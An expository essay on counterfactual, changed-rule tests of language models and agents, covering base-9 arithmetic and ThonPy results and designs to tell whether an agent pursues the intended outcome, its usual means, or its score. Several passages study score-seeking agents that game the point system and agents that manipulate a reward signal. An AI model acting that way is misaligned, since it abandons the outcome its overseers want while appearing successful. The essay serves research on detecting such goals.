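# Testing language-model agents in worlds with changed rules

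## What a changed-rule test is

A changed-rule test is a task for a language model (a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next) in which researchers alter a condition that people normally take for granted. For example, 27 + 62 is normally 89. If the model is first told that all numbers are in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, the correct answer becomes 100, because 7 + 2 makes nine, which is written as 0 with 1 carried, and 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. A model that answers 100 has worked in base 9, while one that answers 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number, has done ordinary addition despite the instruction. Another wrong answer, such as 90, would reflect a different mistake.

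Changed-rule tests help distinguish general procedures from memorized answers. Training text is full of base-10 sums, so a model may get them right because it has learned to add or because its training data included the same sums or near copies. Its score looks the same either way. Sums in base 9 are much rarer. A model with a general procedure for addition should be able to adapt it to base 9, while a model that relies mostly on stored results should do worse.

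### Tasks and worlds

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, put this into a simple notation. A task is a function

f_w : X → Y

where X is the set of possible inputs, Y the set of possible outputs, and w the world, meaning the conditions under which someone evaluates the function. For addition the input is an expression such as 27 + 62, and w includes the number base. The default world is the set of conditions behind most examples of the task in ordinary text. A counterfactual world is any variation on it, and it need not be exotic. Base 9 is not a new idea, some chess variants start with the knights and bishops swapped, and several programming languages count the positions in a list from 1 where Python counts from 0.

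An ordinary test of generalisation varies the input x within the same world w, for example by setting new sums in the same arithmetic. Wu and colleagues instead keep the task f fixed and change w. One part of their prompt describes the task and the input, and another describes the world. The model's answer, h(f, w, x), is the output it assigns the highest probability given both parts. They compare how often h agrees with f_w in the default world and in the counterfactual one.

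That comparison means little unless the test items have different answers in the two worlds and the task is about equally hard in both. Many items have the same answer in both worlds. For example, 12 + 25 is 37 in base 9 as well as in base 10, because nothing carries. Wu and colleagues therefore kept only sums whose answers differ. Equal difficulty is hard to guarantee. They acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit to handle, and that sums in base 9 have more digits on average. These differences alone could cause a small gap in performance between the worlds.

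Wu and colleagues call w a "world model", which is unfortunate because the phrase more often means an agent's representation of how its actions change its surroundings. Their w is a fact about the task, whether or not the agent represents it correctly.

A model may give a wrong answer in a counterfactual world because the instruction to use base 9, for example, had no effect. To test for this, Wu and colleagues add a comprehension check, a much easier question that comes with the same description of the world and also has a different answer in each world. For number bases the check is counting, where the number after 18 is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9. The check uses 100 numbers that end in the highest digit of the base, where the model should carry, and 100 that end in 0, where it should not. A model that has only picked up that carrying happens more often than usual will make mistakes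 on the second 100.

Suppose a model answers 89 to the original sum. If it also gives 19 as the number after 18, it never took in the description of base 9. If it correctly gives 20, it took in the rule but did not apply it to the harder task. Both cases are reversion, which means answering or acting as if the default world still held, but only the second provides much evidence about the model's ability to add.

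The check is still imprecise. Wu and colleagues chose their easy questions by intuition, and some of them require the skill being tested. In the check for ThonPy, their invented version of Python that counts list positions from 1, the model has to run tiny programs, such as one that prints the fourth character of "qrstu". A model that is bad at running programs may fail for reasons unrelated to where counting starts.

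### How the tests differ

In the base-9 addition test, the researchers tell the model the rule, the model answers one question, and nothing changes halfway through. Other tests differ from this one in several ways.

Changed-rule tests differ most in whether the model gets the rule in the prompt (a stated rule) or has to work it out from observation or feedback (a hidden rule). There are degrees in between. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a set of simulated universes with unfamiliar laws, the prompt includes a warning that physics may differ from ours but leaves out the force law, the field equation and whether there are hidden types of particle. The model proposes experiments, receives the resulting trajectories, and must submit the law in words and as a working Python function. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the warning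 too. In LongChang, its simulated room of balls and boxes, heavier objects might fall more slowly than light ones, and nobody tells the model that anything is unusual or that there is something to discover. Both are altered-physics worlds, which are counterfactual worlds where one or more physical laws differ from the real ones.

When the rule is hidden, researchers cannot simply check whether the model understood it, because the model is never told what it is. A model that carries on as if ordinary physics held may have missed the anomaly, noticed it but inferred the wrong law, or inferred the right law and failed to use it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) treats this return to ordinary physics as direct evidence about a model's physical reasoning. That seems fair up to a point, but the wrong prediction alone does not show which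 of these failures caused it. To find out, researchers need the model's notes or its choice of experiments.

Changed rules also differ in how much they conflict with common knowledge. Base 9 is only unusual, but safe lava contradicts an assumption behind nearly every text about lava. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests the contradictory kind with Baba Is You, a puzzle game whose rules are short sentences made of word blocks on the board. The player can change the rules by pushing the blocks. WALL IS STOP gives ordinary walls, while WALL IS YOU makes the player control the wall. Some levels have rules that agree with common sense, and others have rules that violate it. The levels that agree serve as a baseline, since a model that cannot solve them has trouble with the puzzles themselves, regardless of how well it handles strange rules.

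Some of their levels change the rules during play. The player might build WALL IS PASS to get out of an enclosure, then break the sentence up so that the wall blocks a pursuer. A model that still tries to walk through the wall after the sentence is broken up has failed to update, an error that cannot occur when the rules are fixed. A researcher who counts every rule error as reversion to the default world would misclassify this one, because the model is still applying WALL IS PASS, which is not a default rule.

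Rule changes also differ in depth, and it is easy to give a model too much credit for handling a shallow one. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can sometimes translate a changed task back into the familiar one and solve that, without ever reasoning in the new world. For example, if a logic puzzle about dogs is made absurd by replacing every "dogs" with "headphones", putting the dogs back restores the old puzzle. A simple translation fails in ThonPy, because subtracting one from every position gives wrong results when the program uses a dictionary, whose keys do not shift. The line between shallow and deep changes is not perfectly sharp. Wu and colleagues count number bases among the deep changes, yet the check of 27 + 62 above worked by converting to base 10 and back. But that conversion requires knowing what base 9 is, which is presumably what they care about.

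### Agents and harnesses

On its own, a language model takes in text, puts out text and stops, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop. If the task is to push a ball across a simulated room, the harness sends the model a description of the room, and the model replies with an action, such as a push on the red ball. The harness carries out the push in the simulation and sends back the new positions. This repeats until the model stops or runs out of turns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness.

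On that definition, the single question is not really a separate kind of test. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats one call to a model as the limiting case of an agent, with a single answer and no outside action. Longer tests give errors room to build on each other. They also add a second possible cause of failure, the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the model and the harness together. This seems especially awkward for changed-rule tests. If the harness drops old messages to save space, including the one with the rule in it, the agent may go back to ordinary physics for a reason that has little to do with the model.

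### Understanding and goals

The discussion so far has been about whether the model works out the changed rule and uses it. With agents, it also matters whether the agent still pursues the intended outcome, the state of affairs that the task-giver wants. In base-9 addition, the two are hardly different, because the task-giver wants only the correct sum.

Suppose an agent must keep the water in a tank liquid, in a simulated world where heating water freezes it. In the default world, the heater is the means and liquid water is the intended outcome. The agent turns the heater on. It may not have understood the changed rule, or it may have understood it but learned in training to run heaters whenever water gets cold, rather than to keep water liquid. The log of its actions looks the same in both cases, and telling them apart takes a more careful design than simply changing the rule. Such a test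 must also keep the agent's mission constant, so that we can judge whether the agent kept to it. *NovGrid* (2022), a grid world for testing how agents respond to novelty, does this by changing objects, or what actions require and do, while leaving the mission the same.

An agent can also achieve the outcome the task-giver wants without earning a good score, the number or test result researchers use to measure success. Anthropic mentions a flight-booking problem in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy. The test as written counted this as a failure, though the solution was better for the customer. Presumably an agent can also score well without achieving the outcome the task-giver wants.

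The question about goals is older than language-model agents. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent that predicts the results of its actions with a model of its environment, which he calls an ontology. Its programmers define its goal as a utility function that assigns a number to each possible state in that model. The agent then replaces the model with a better one. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not contain them at all. The agent still has its utility function, but the function no longer applies to anything in its model.

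One way around this is to define the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, since the set of possible perceptions stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

De Blanc instead proposes translating the old model's utility function, U, to the new model. He looks for a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one, and values each new state s by U(φ(s)). The map should make the two models agree as closely as possible about what each action does and what the sensors will show. It can also assign a new state probabilities over old states, in which case the new state's value is the average of U. He tries this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that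 it believes has four cells but turns out to have five. His program matches the ends with the ends and splits the new middle cell about evenly between the two old interior cells, so only the right-hand end of the longer corridor has any value. This is the result anyone would want, but the example is easy because the agent's sensors identify the right-hand end in both models. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

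The temperature agent undergoes an ontology shift, which is a change in the basic kinds of thing that a world model contains, not only in how those things behave. LessWrong's *ontology identification* gives a similar example with diamonds. An agent has the goal of making as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms each bound to four others. It then learns that atoms have parts. The sensible response is to reinterpret carbon as any nucleus with six protons. But carbon-14 also has six protons, and two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. The old definition doesn't settle whether diamond made from carbon-14 counts, because it came from a world model without neutrons.

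Most changed-rule tests are less drastic. In Baba Is You, a wall that the player can walk through is still a wall and only its behaviour is new, although Xu and colleagues speak of "ontological restructuring" in the game. (WALL IS YOU is more of a borderline case.) The hidden particle types of *DiscoverPhysics* come closer, since a model may have to add a kind of thing to its account of the world before it can explain the trajectories. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, distinguishes changes in how finely a model describes the world, as when atoms give way to smaller particles, from changes of context, where the level of detail stays the same but the circumstances around the goal have changed enough to need reassessing. The tank of water is a change of context. "Liquid water" still means the same thing and only the way to get it is different, so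 an agent that keeps to its goal there has not fully faced de Blanc's problem.

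## What behaviour after a rule change can reveal about a goal

Suppose the agent that has to keep a tank of water liquid also earns a point for each hour it succeeds. Its goal could be liquid water, a running heater or points. As long as running the heater keeps the water liquid and earns points, an agent with any of these goals will do the same thing every cold night, so observing it for longer won't show which goal it has.

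If a rule change makes heating freeze water, an agent that knows about the change and whose goal is liquid water will leave the heater off, while one whose goal is to keep the heater running will turn it on. An agent whose goal is to earn points will also leave the heater off, so the experimenter has to change what earns points as well to distinguish it from the agent whose goal is liquid water.

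Psychologists who study animals have made the same argument. Evolution has fitted animals' behaviour to their natural surroundings so well that even a reflex looks sensible there. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, conclude that the only way to tell whether an animal acts on a belief and a desire is to watch it where its actions don't have their natural consequences. Something similar seems true of language models, whose training has fitted their behaviour to the default world.

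Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks on a straight runway with a food cup that moved whenever the chick did. For half of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction and twice as far, so they could only reach it by walking away from it. For the others, it moved half as far, so they just had to walk further than usual. Each chick had 100 trials over ten days. The chicks in the reversed world reached the food on 22% of trials if everything they could see moved with the cup, and on 35% if the cup moved alone. The other chicks reached it on 94% and 99% of trials, even though Hershberger started them further away as they improved. When he switched the machinery off, every group succeeded at least 96% of the time. The chicks from the reversed world evidently still wanted the food and could walk to it, but most of the time they couldn't walk away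 from it to get it.

### Two designs from animal learning

*Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* applies the classic criteria, under which an action is goal-directed if it depends both on how much the animal currently values the outcome and on whether the action causes that outcome. Each criterion has a standard experiment.

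Outcome devaluation changes the value of an outcome but not the causal link between the action and that outcome. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes the typical version, in which rats learn to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. The experimenters then let them have as much as they want of one, say the pellets, before giving them access to both levers, which no longer deliver anything. Rats typically press the pellet lever less than the sugar lever, as they should if they press to get the outcome. The levers deliver nothing because a rat that received an unwanted pellet after each press could learn during the test to leave that lever alone. Without deliveries, it has to rely on what it already knows about which lever gives what.

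*A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* followed the lever test with ten minutes of free access to both foods, to verify that the rats had lost interest in one of them. This serves much the same purpose as a comprehension check. Without it, it would be unclear whether a rat that kept pressing the pellet lever still wanted pellets.

The other experiment, contingency degradation, breaks the link between action and outcome without changing the outcome's value. An animal learns to press a lever for a pellet, and then pellets start to arrive whether or not it presses. Animals then press less, according to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. *Controlling one's world* used this design with marmosets that had learned two actions for two kinds of juice. The experimenters began giving one juice without requiring the action, and counted a marmoset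 as goal-directed if it performed that action less than it had while the link was intact.

A rule change that stops the usual method from working resembles contingency degradation, but is often harsher because the method may now do harm. An animal or agent that keeps using the method has failed the test, but this can happen for several reasons. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* lists a lack of causal knowledge, a problem with how the animal values the outcome, and an inability to combine the two.

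Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a machine version of devaluation that would separate some of these causes. Their interest is in psychiatry, where patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often keep responding for outcomes that have become worthless. The two rival explanations are that these patients have a weak grasp of which response produces which outcome, or that repetition has built habits strong enough to override their goals.

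In the proposed experiment, an agent learns from rewards to give certain responses to certain cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains at length. The experimenters then make an outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent. They test both copies without feedback and check separately whether each knows which response earns which outcome. Finally, they switch off the internal pathway from cue to response, if they can isolate one. If habit makes an agent keep responding for the worthless outcome, only the copy with long training should do so. That copy should still know what each response earns, and it should stop once the pathway is off. If weak knowledge is the cause, both copies should keep responding and do badly on the knowledge test, and switching off the pathway should not stop them.

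Schulz and Scheuber rely mostly on the switching-off, partly because training text describes habits, and a language model could appear to have a habit just by continuing a pattern from that text. The experiment is still a proposal, and long training may not produce a habit at all. Schulz and Scheuber mention five failed attempts to create habits in healthy people through extra training.

Agents also differ from the rats in having no appetite to satisfy, and this difference seems hard to remove. Eating pellets changes what a rat wants without teaching it anything about levers, whereas telling an agent that an outcome is now worthless is very close to giving it a new instruction.

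### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

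Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the wrong way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter lowers the chance that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these probabilities swap and the mouse should go left. It will do so only if it is aware of the change, for example from many trials with the new odds.

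The mouse also adapts to the ice. If it usually slipped, it would do best to set off away from the cheese. This might suggest that the mouse cares about its position. To test whether the mouse values position for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues cut the link between position and cheese, so that where the mouse ends up doesn't affect whether it eats. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, position was only a means of getting cheese. In general, an agent values something for its own sake if its policy still responds to changes in how that thing comes about when the thing no longer affects anything else.

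For the tank, this would mean disconnecting the heater from the water and then swapping the heater's on and off buttons. An agent that wants liquid water no longer has any reason to care about the buttons. An agent that wants the heater running will find the new on button. An agent that has only learned to press a certain button when it gets cold will press the same button as before, which now turns the heater off. Only the second agent is pursuing the means, a running heater, although people might also describe the third as attached to it.

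Under this definition, a thermostat on its own isn't an agent, because it won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems produced by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy is fixed.

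A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, usually stay fixed during a test. But the model can still change its behaviour after reading about a new rule or seeing its actions fail. It may do so for some rule changes but not others, so a language-model agent could count as an agent with respect to only some changes.

### How long an agent should persist

An agent that has to discover a rule change will take some time to abandon its usual method, even if it has the intended goal. In an invented example, an agent treats patients one after another and chooses either a pill or rest for each. In the default world, the pill cures with probability 0.9 and rest with probability 0.1. In the altered world, these probabilities are swapped. The agent's goal is to cure patients, and it initially assigns a 95% probability to being in the default world.

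The first patient takes the pill and isn't cured. A failure of the pill has probability 0.1 in the default world and 0.9 in the altered one, so by Bayes' rule the agent's belief in the default world becomes

0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68.

At that belief, the pill still has about a 64% chance of curing the patient, against 36% for rest, so the agent should choose the pill again. If the second patient isn't cured either, the belief falls to 0.19. Rest now has about a 75% chance, and the agent should switch. Trying rest earlier as an experiment would not help, because in this example the pill and rest are equally informative about which world the agent is in.

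Early persistence with the pill is therefore no evidence of a wrong goal. How much persistence is reasonable depends on how sure the agent was of the default world at first. Each failure of the pill divides the odds on that world by nine. An agent that starts 95% sure has odds of 19 to 1 and needs two failures before the changed world becomes more likely, while one that starts 99.9% sure needs four. A language model was trained on a lot of text in which pills work, so four failures may not be excessive. But if the prompt states the changed rule and the agent believes it, even its first use of the pill needs explaining.

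The pattern of an agent's persistence can reveal more about its goal than how long it persists. Heyes and Dickinson describe pigeons that peck at a small visual signal after learning that it predicts food. The experimenters then cancel the food whenever a pigeon pecks. Pecking dies away, since the signal no longer predicts food. But once the bird stops pecking, the signal is followed by food again and the pecking returns, often in cycles that continue indefinitely. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that animals in such experiments keep responding because occasional success, like that of Hershberger's chicks, is enough to sustain their belief that approaching the food works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon goes back to pecking after it has obtained food by *not* pecking. In the pill example, the equivalent would be an agent that returns to pills because rest has just cured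 someone. Slow learning can't explain that, because every cure by rest should make the agent less inclined to use the pill.

### Telling four agents apart

Bennett (1991) argues in *How to read minds in behavior* that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. An experimenter who wants to know why an agent hands out pills therefore has to ask about its beliefs as well as watch what it does.

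Suppose the agent in the pill example is instructed to cure the patients, earns a point for each cure, and has seen enough failures that it should have switched. The experimenter can ask the belief question, which is which treatment is more likely to cure the next patient. The experimenter can also watch what the agent does under the changed rule while cures still earn points. A third test is a score change, in which the agent learns that it will now earn a point for each pill it hands out, whether or not anyone recovers, while the instruction stays the same. Four possible agents would respond as follows.

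| Agent | Belief question | Rule change, points for cures | Rule change and score change, points for pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-seeking, updated beliefs | Rest | Rest | Rest |
| Outcome-seeking, stale beliefs | Pill | Pill | Pill |
| Attached to the means | Rest | Pill | Pill |
| Score-seeking | Rest | Rest | Pill |

The experimenter needs all three columns to tell the agents apart. Without the score change, the score-seeking agent looks the same as the outcome-seeking agent with updated beliefs. Without the belief question, an agent attached to the pill looks the same as one that wants cures and still believes the pill works. Without the trial in which cures still earn points, the agent attached to the pill and the score-seeking agent give the same answers.

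The least informative result is an agent that answers "pill" in every column. The table assumes that the agent attached to the pill and the score-seeking agent have both learned the new rule, but either would also answer "pill" throughout if it hadn't. The experimenter can only teach such an agent the rule and repeat the test.

The belief question might draw the agent's attention to something it had overlooked and so change what it does next, although experimenters can avoid this by asking an identical copy instead. The answer might also not reflect what guides the agent's actions. *Technical Report* (2025), which evaluates whether language-model agents drift from their goals, found that the agents' stated goals generally matched their behaviour, which is mildly reassuring.

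The four agents aren't the only possible ones either. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the experimenter's model leaves out the true goal, whatever causes that goal will look like the goal. An agent that wanted its patients' thanks would seem to belong in the first row of the table until someone arranged for patients to recover without being grateful.

### What the test cannot settle

Even a competent agent whose goal is known can be hard to predict after a rule change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for an agent that chooses whatever is best according to its own causal model of the world. They assume, generously, that the observer can see how well each action serves the agent's goal, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are exactly right for the environment it trained in. But the observer doesn't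 know the rest of the agent's causal model.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. They construct two causal models that agree on everything anyone could observe in training, where treatment 1 succeeds in 60% of cases and treatment 0 in 40%. The models disagree once patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Under the first model, treatment 1 then succeeds in 80% of cases and treatment 0 in 20%. Under the second, treatment 0 succeeds in 80% and treatment 1 in 40%. The AI's choice may depend only on which model it learned, so an observer can't conclude that it has stopped caring about health if it switches to treatment 0, or that it is attached to treatment 1 if it doesn't switch.

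An observer can use an agent's old behaviour to narrow down what it will do after a rule change, but how far depends on the change. If the change fixes a variable at a value that was already common in training, the observer can sometimes rule out an action. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out nothing if the agent learns only that something has changed, not how. *DiscoverPhysics* gives the model this kind of warning, but the model can then run experiments.

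All of this assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal. When Bellot and colleagues let the agent pursue a private goal that is only correlated with the one the observer sees, their bounds become wider. Without any assumption about how the two goals are related, the agent's behaviour in training can't be used to predict what it will choose after the rules change.

Other results are more hopeful. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives an algorithm that recovers an approximate world model from a capable agent's policy. The approximation improves as the agent performs better or can achieve more complex goals, so behaviour across enough varied tasks could reveal a good deal about an agent's beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result about goals from earlier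 work. An experimenter who can design any environment can in principle identify an agent's goal, provided that the agent observes everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues think these conditions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. That seems right, since altered worlds are where one would least expect perfect generalisation.

A lack of ability can also pass for a lack of the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by measuring an agent against what it could achieve if it made full use of its own abilities. They define goal-directedness as

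GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the agent's average result, R₀ the result of acting at random, and R* the best result possible with the agent's abilities.

An agent in the altered pill world might know that rest is better but mix up the order forms a quarter of the time. Random choice cures 50% of patients and flawless treatment cures 90%, but the best this agent can do is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it cures 70%, its goal-directedness is 1. Measured against flawless treatment, it would score 0.5 and seem only partly committed to curing patients.

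To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues test the component skills separately. In one task, the agent has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks it can measure only imprecisely. They first find out how accurately the agent measures a single block, then simulate the towers an agent with those errors could build. In a changed-rule test, the skill tests would also have to use the changed rule. A low result would still not reveal what the agent was pursuing instead, if anything.

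Sometimes the experimenter has changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that work for sugar solution. Shifting the rats from hunger to thirst doesn't affect how hard they work unless they have previously had both the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this would expect a change and, seeing none, wrongly conclude that the rats weren't acting on a desire.

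The source of the goal also matters. If the prompt tells the agent to cure patients and it switches to rest as the treatment, it has followed an instruction, which is weak evidence of what it would pursue without one. Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal, and the term usually refers to a goal the agent acquired in training.

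Schulz and Scheuber offer two ways to separate the sources. The first is to start a new conversation with nothing carried over, which removes behaviour that depends on the prompt but not behaviour that comes from the weights. An experimenter could leave out any mention of cures in the new conversation and see whether the agent still hands out pills. The second is to test a "told copy", a copy of the model from before the training in question, which reads the training history but doesn't train on it. If the told copy also keeps handing out pills, a description alone was enough to produce the behaviour, and the experimenter can't attribute it to the training.

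### New behaviour or new kinds of thing

The pill example changes what familiar things do, and whether that is an ontology shift is debatable. Bellot and colleagues' formal definition of a shift suggests that it isn't, because the two environments they describe have the same variables and differ in one or more of the mechanisms that set them. On this view, the altered pill world still contains pills, rest and patients. A patient is still either cured or not, so the agent's utility function applies without translation, and De Blanc's map from new states to old ones can send each state to itself.

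On the other hand, many things are defined by what they do. A heater that freezes water is arguably not a heater. If force sets speed rather than acceleration, a ball stops as soon as nobody pushes it, so it no longer has momentum in the sense of a tendency to keep moving. An agent with a goal about momentum would be in much the same position as de Blanc's temperature agent, which finds no atoms in its new model.

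De Blanc's own method lends some support to this view, because it matches new states to old ones partly by what each action does. If his corridor agent had no sensors to identify the ends, and the left and right actions swapped effects, the best match would be a mirror image. The agent would then value the left-hand end instead of the right, so a change in dynamics alone would change what its goal referred to.

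Kenton and colleagues add that the choice of variables depends on how the modeller frames the system, so "the same variables" may not be enough to decide the question. A doctor might model the altered world using only pills and patients, while a chemist might need to include substances that don't exist in our world.

It seems best to decide case by case. If the agent can still tell whether it has achieved its goal, using the concepts it already had, only the means have changed. This is true of both the pill and the tank. De Blanc's problem arises only if the goal refers to something that doesn't exist under the new laws, as the goal of conserving a ball's momentum would in a world where force sets speed.

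## Single questions with the changed rule stated

The argument over what changed rules reveal about language models starts with experiments Wu and colleagues ran in 2023. They built 11 tasks, each with a default version and one or more counterfactual versions that change a rule. The tasks were adding numbers, running programs, writing programs, finding the subject and verb of a sentence, judging logical arguments, placing objects in a room, drawing, fingering chords, recalling notes from famous melodies, chess, and the card game SET. In the counterfactual versions, for example, sentences put the verb first, north and south swap places, or one guitar string has a different pitch.

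"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of PaLM-2. For most tasks, the models answered once directly and once with "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. With few exceptions, every model did worse in the counterfactual world. GPT-4 was the strongest of the four and usually passed the comprehension checks, so its results are the easiest to interpret.

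### Sums, programs and chess

For arithmetic, each model had to solve 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. These are GPT-4's scores, as percentages:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
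| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100 | 91.0 | 100 |

When GPT-4 answered directly, it got every base-10 sum right but fewer than a quarter of the base-9 sums. Its 90% score on the comprehension check shows that it had mostly understood the instruction. A model that ignored the base would still score 50% on that check, because half of the numbers need no carry, but GPT-4 must also have got at least 80 of the 100 that do. Claude and PaLM-2 scored 47.5% and 53.5%, about what they would have got by ignoring the base, so their near-zero scores on the base-9 sums are little evidence of whether they can add in base 9.

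Two tasks used ThonPy, the invented version of Python that counts list positions from 1. In the first, the model reads a program and works out its output. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 73.5% in Python and 24.8% in ThonPy on the 113 test cases where the two languages give different outputs, though it passed 90.9% of the comprehension checks. In the second, the model writes a program to a specification. GPT-4's single-attempt success rate fell from 82.5% in Python to 40.5% in ThonPy on the 53 problems whose standard solution breaks in ThonPy. Over all 164 problems, it fell only from 87.4% to 68.2%, because many programs work equally well in both languages.

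In the chess task, the model must judge whether a four-move opening is legal. In the changed version, the knights and bishops start on each other's squares. Wu and colleagues used 400 openings, half of them legal, so guessing would score 50%. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 87.8% in ordinary chess and 53.6% in the changed game. Yet it gave the correct starting squares for the knights and bishops in every comprehension check, so it could report the new setup but couldn't work out which moves were legal from there. The other three models scored between 48% and 60% even in ordinary chess, so their results in the changed game mean very little.

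Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on GPT-4's accuracy. Accuracy rose in bases 9, 11 and 16, and from 20.4% to 44.9% for melodies in an unusual key, but fell by 22 points in base 8. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for similar drops in other tasks. The prompt to reason step by step may make a model treat an easy problem as a hard one, or the model may have memorized the answers without being able to derive them. The second explanation is plausible for base 8, which programmers use. In chess, reasoning helped much more with the ordinary game than with the changed one, so the gap between them widened from 24 points to 34.

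### Common and rare variants

All four models generally did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Bases 9 and 11 are next to base 10, but bases 8 and 16 are much more common in text because they are used in computing, so familiarity seems to have mattered more here than closeness to base 10.

Guitar tunings give a similar comparison. GPT-4 gave correct finger positions for 42.5% of 120 chords in standard tuning. It scored 25.8% in the popular "drop-D" tuning, which lowers the lowest string from E to D, and only 12.5% when the same string was raised to F, which is rare. But it scored 24.2% when the next string was raised from A to B, which Wu and colleagues don't count as a common tuning. With only 120 chords, the evidence that familiarity itself made the difference is fairly weak.

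The spatial task shows that researchers can also be wrong about which world is the default. The model has to give coordinates for objects on the north, south, east or west side of a room. Wu and colleagues made north point towards negative y, as most image software does, and treated the opposite convention as counterfactual. PaLM-2 placed all the objects correctly in 84% of rooms under the supposed default and 95% when north and south were swapped. In some plotting software the y-axis points up, and PaLM-2 may have seen more of that. A "reversion" score would have treated the wrong world as PaLM-2's default.

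### Does a drop in accuracy show recitation?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on procedures that work only in the default world. In most tasks, though, the models beat chance in the counterfactual world, and those that did better in the default world usually did better in the counterfactual world too. Wu and colleagues therefore place the models' behavior on a continuum between reasoning and reciting, and don't claim that the models merely recite. This conclusion depends on ruling out other reasons for the drop in performance in the counterfactual world.

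The order of GPT-4's arithmetic results counts against one explanation, that the changed task is harder. If digits beyond 9 made a base hard, GPT-4 should do worse in base 16, which has six of them, than in base 11, which has one. If longer sums were the trouble, it should do worse in base 8 than in base 9. GPT-4 did better in base 16 than in base 11, and better in base 8 than in base 9.

The objection is stronger for melodies. A model that remembers "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in C major and has to give its fifth note in another key may first recall the note and then transpose it, which takes two steps where the default task takes one. Wu and colleagues reply that needing to go through C major may be a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned the usual case too specifically. But they also point out that musicians often transpose this way, and a musician who does so is not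 just reciting.

Lack of practice is harder to rule out. Someone who has only ever added in base 10 will probably be slow and make mistakes in base 9, even if they fully understand addition. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would do worse under a time limit but not if they had plenty of time to think and revise, though they didn't test any people.

A model can write more before answering, and it can read worked examples. Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. Those examples can't contain the answers to a thousand other sums, so GPT-4 must have had some adaptable procedure for adding. The gap with base 10 didn't close completely, and the gains were levelling off by the sixteenth example, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that more examples alone wouldn't close it.

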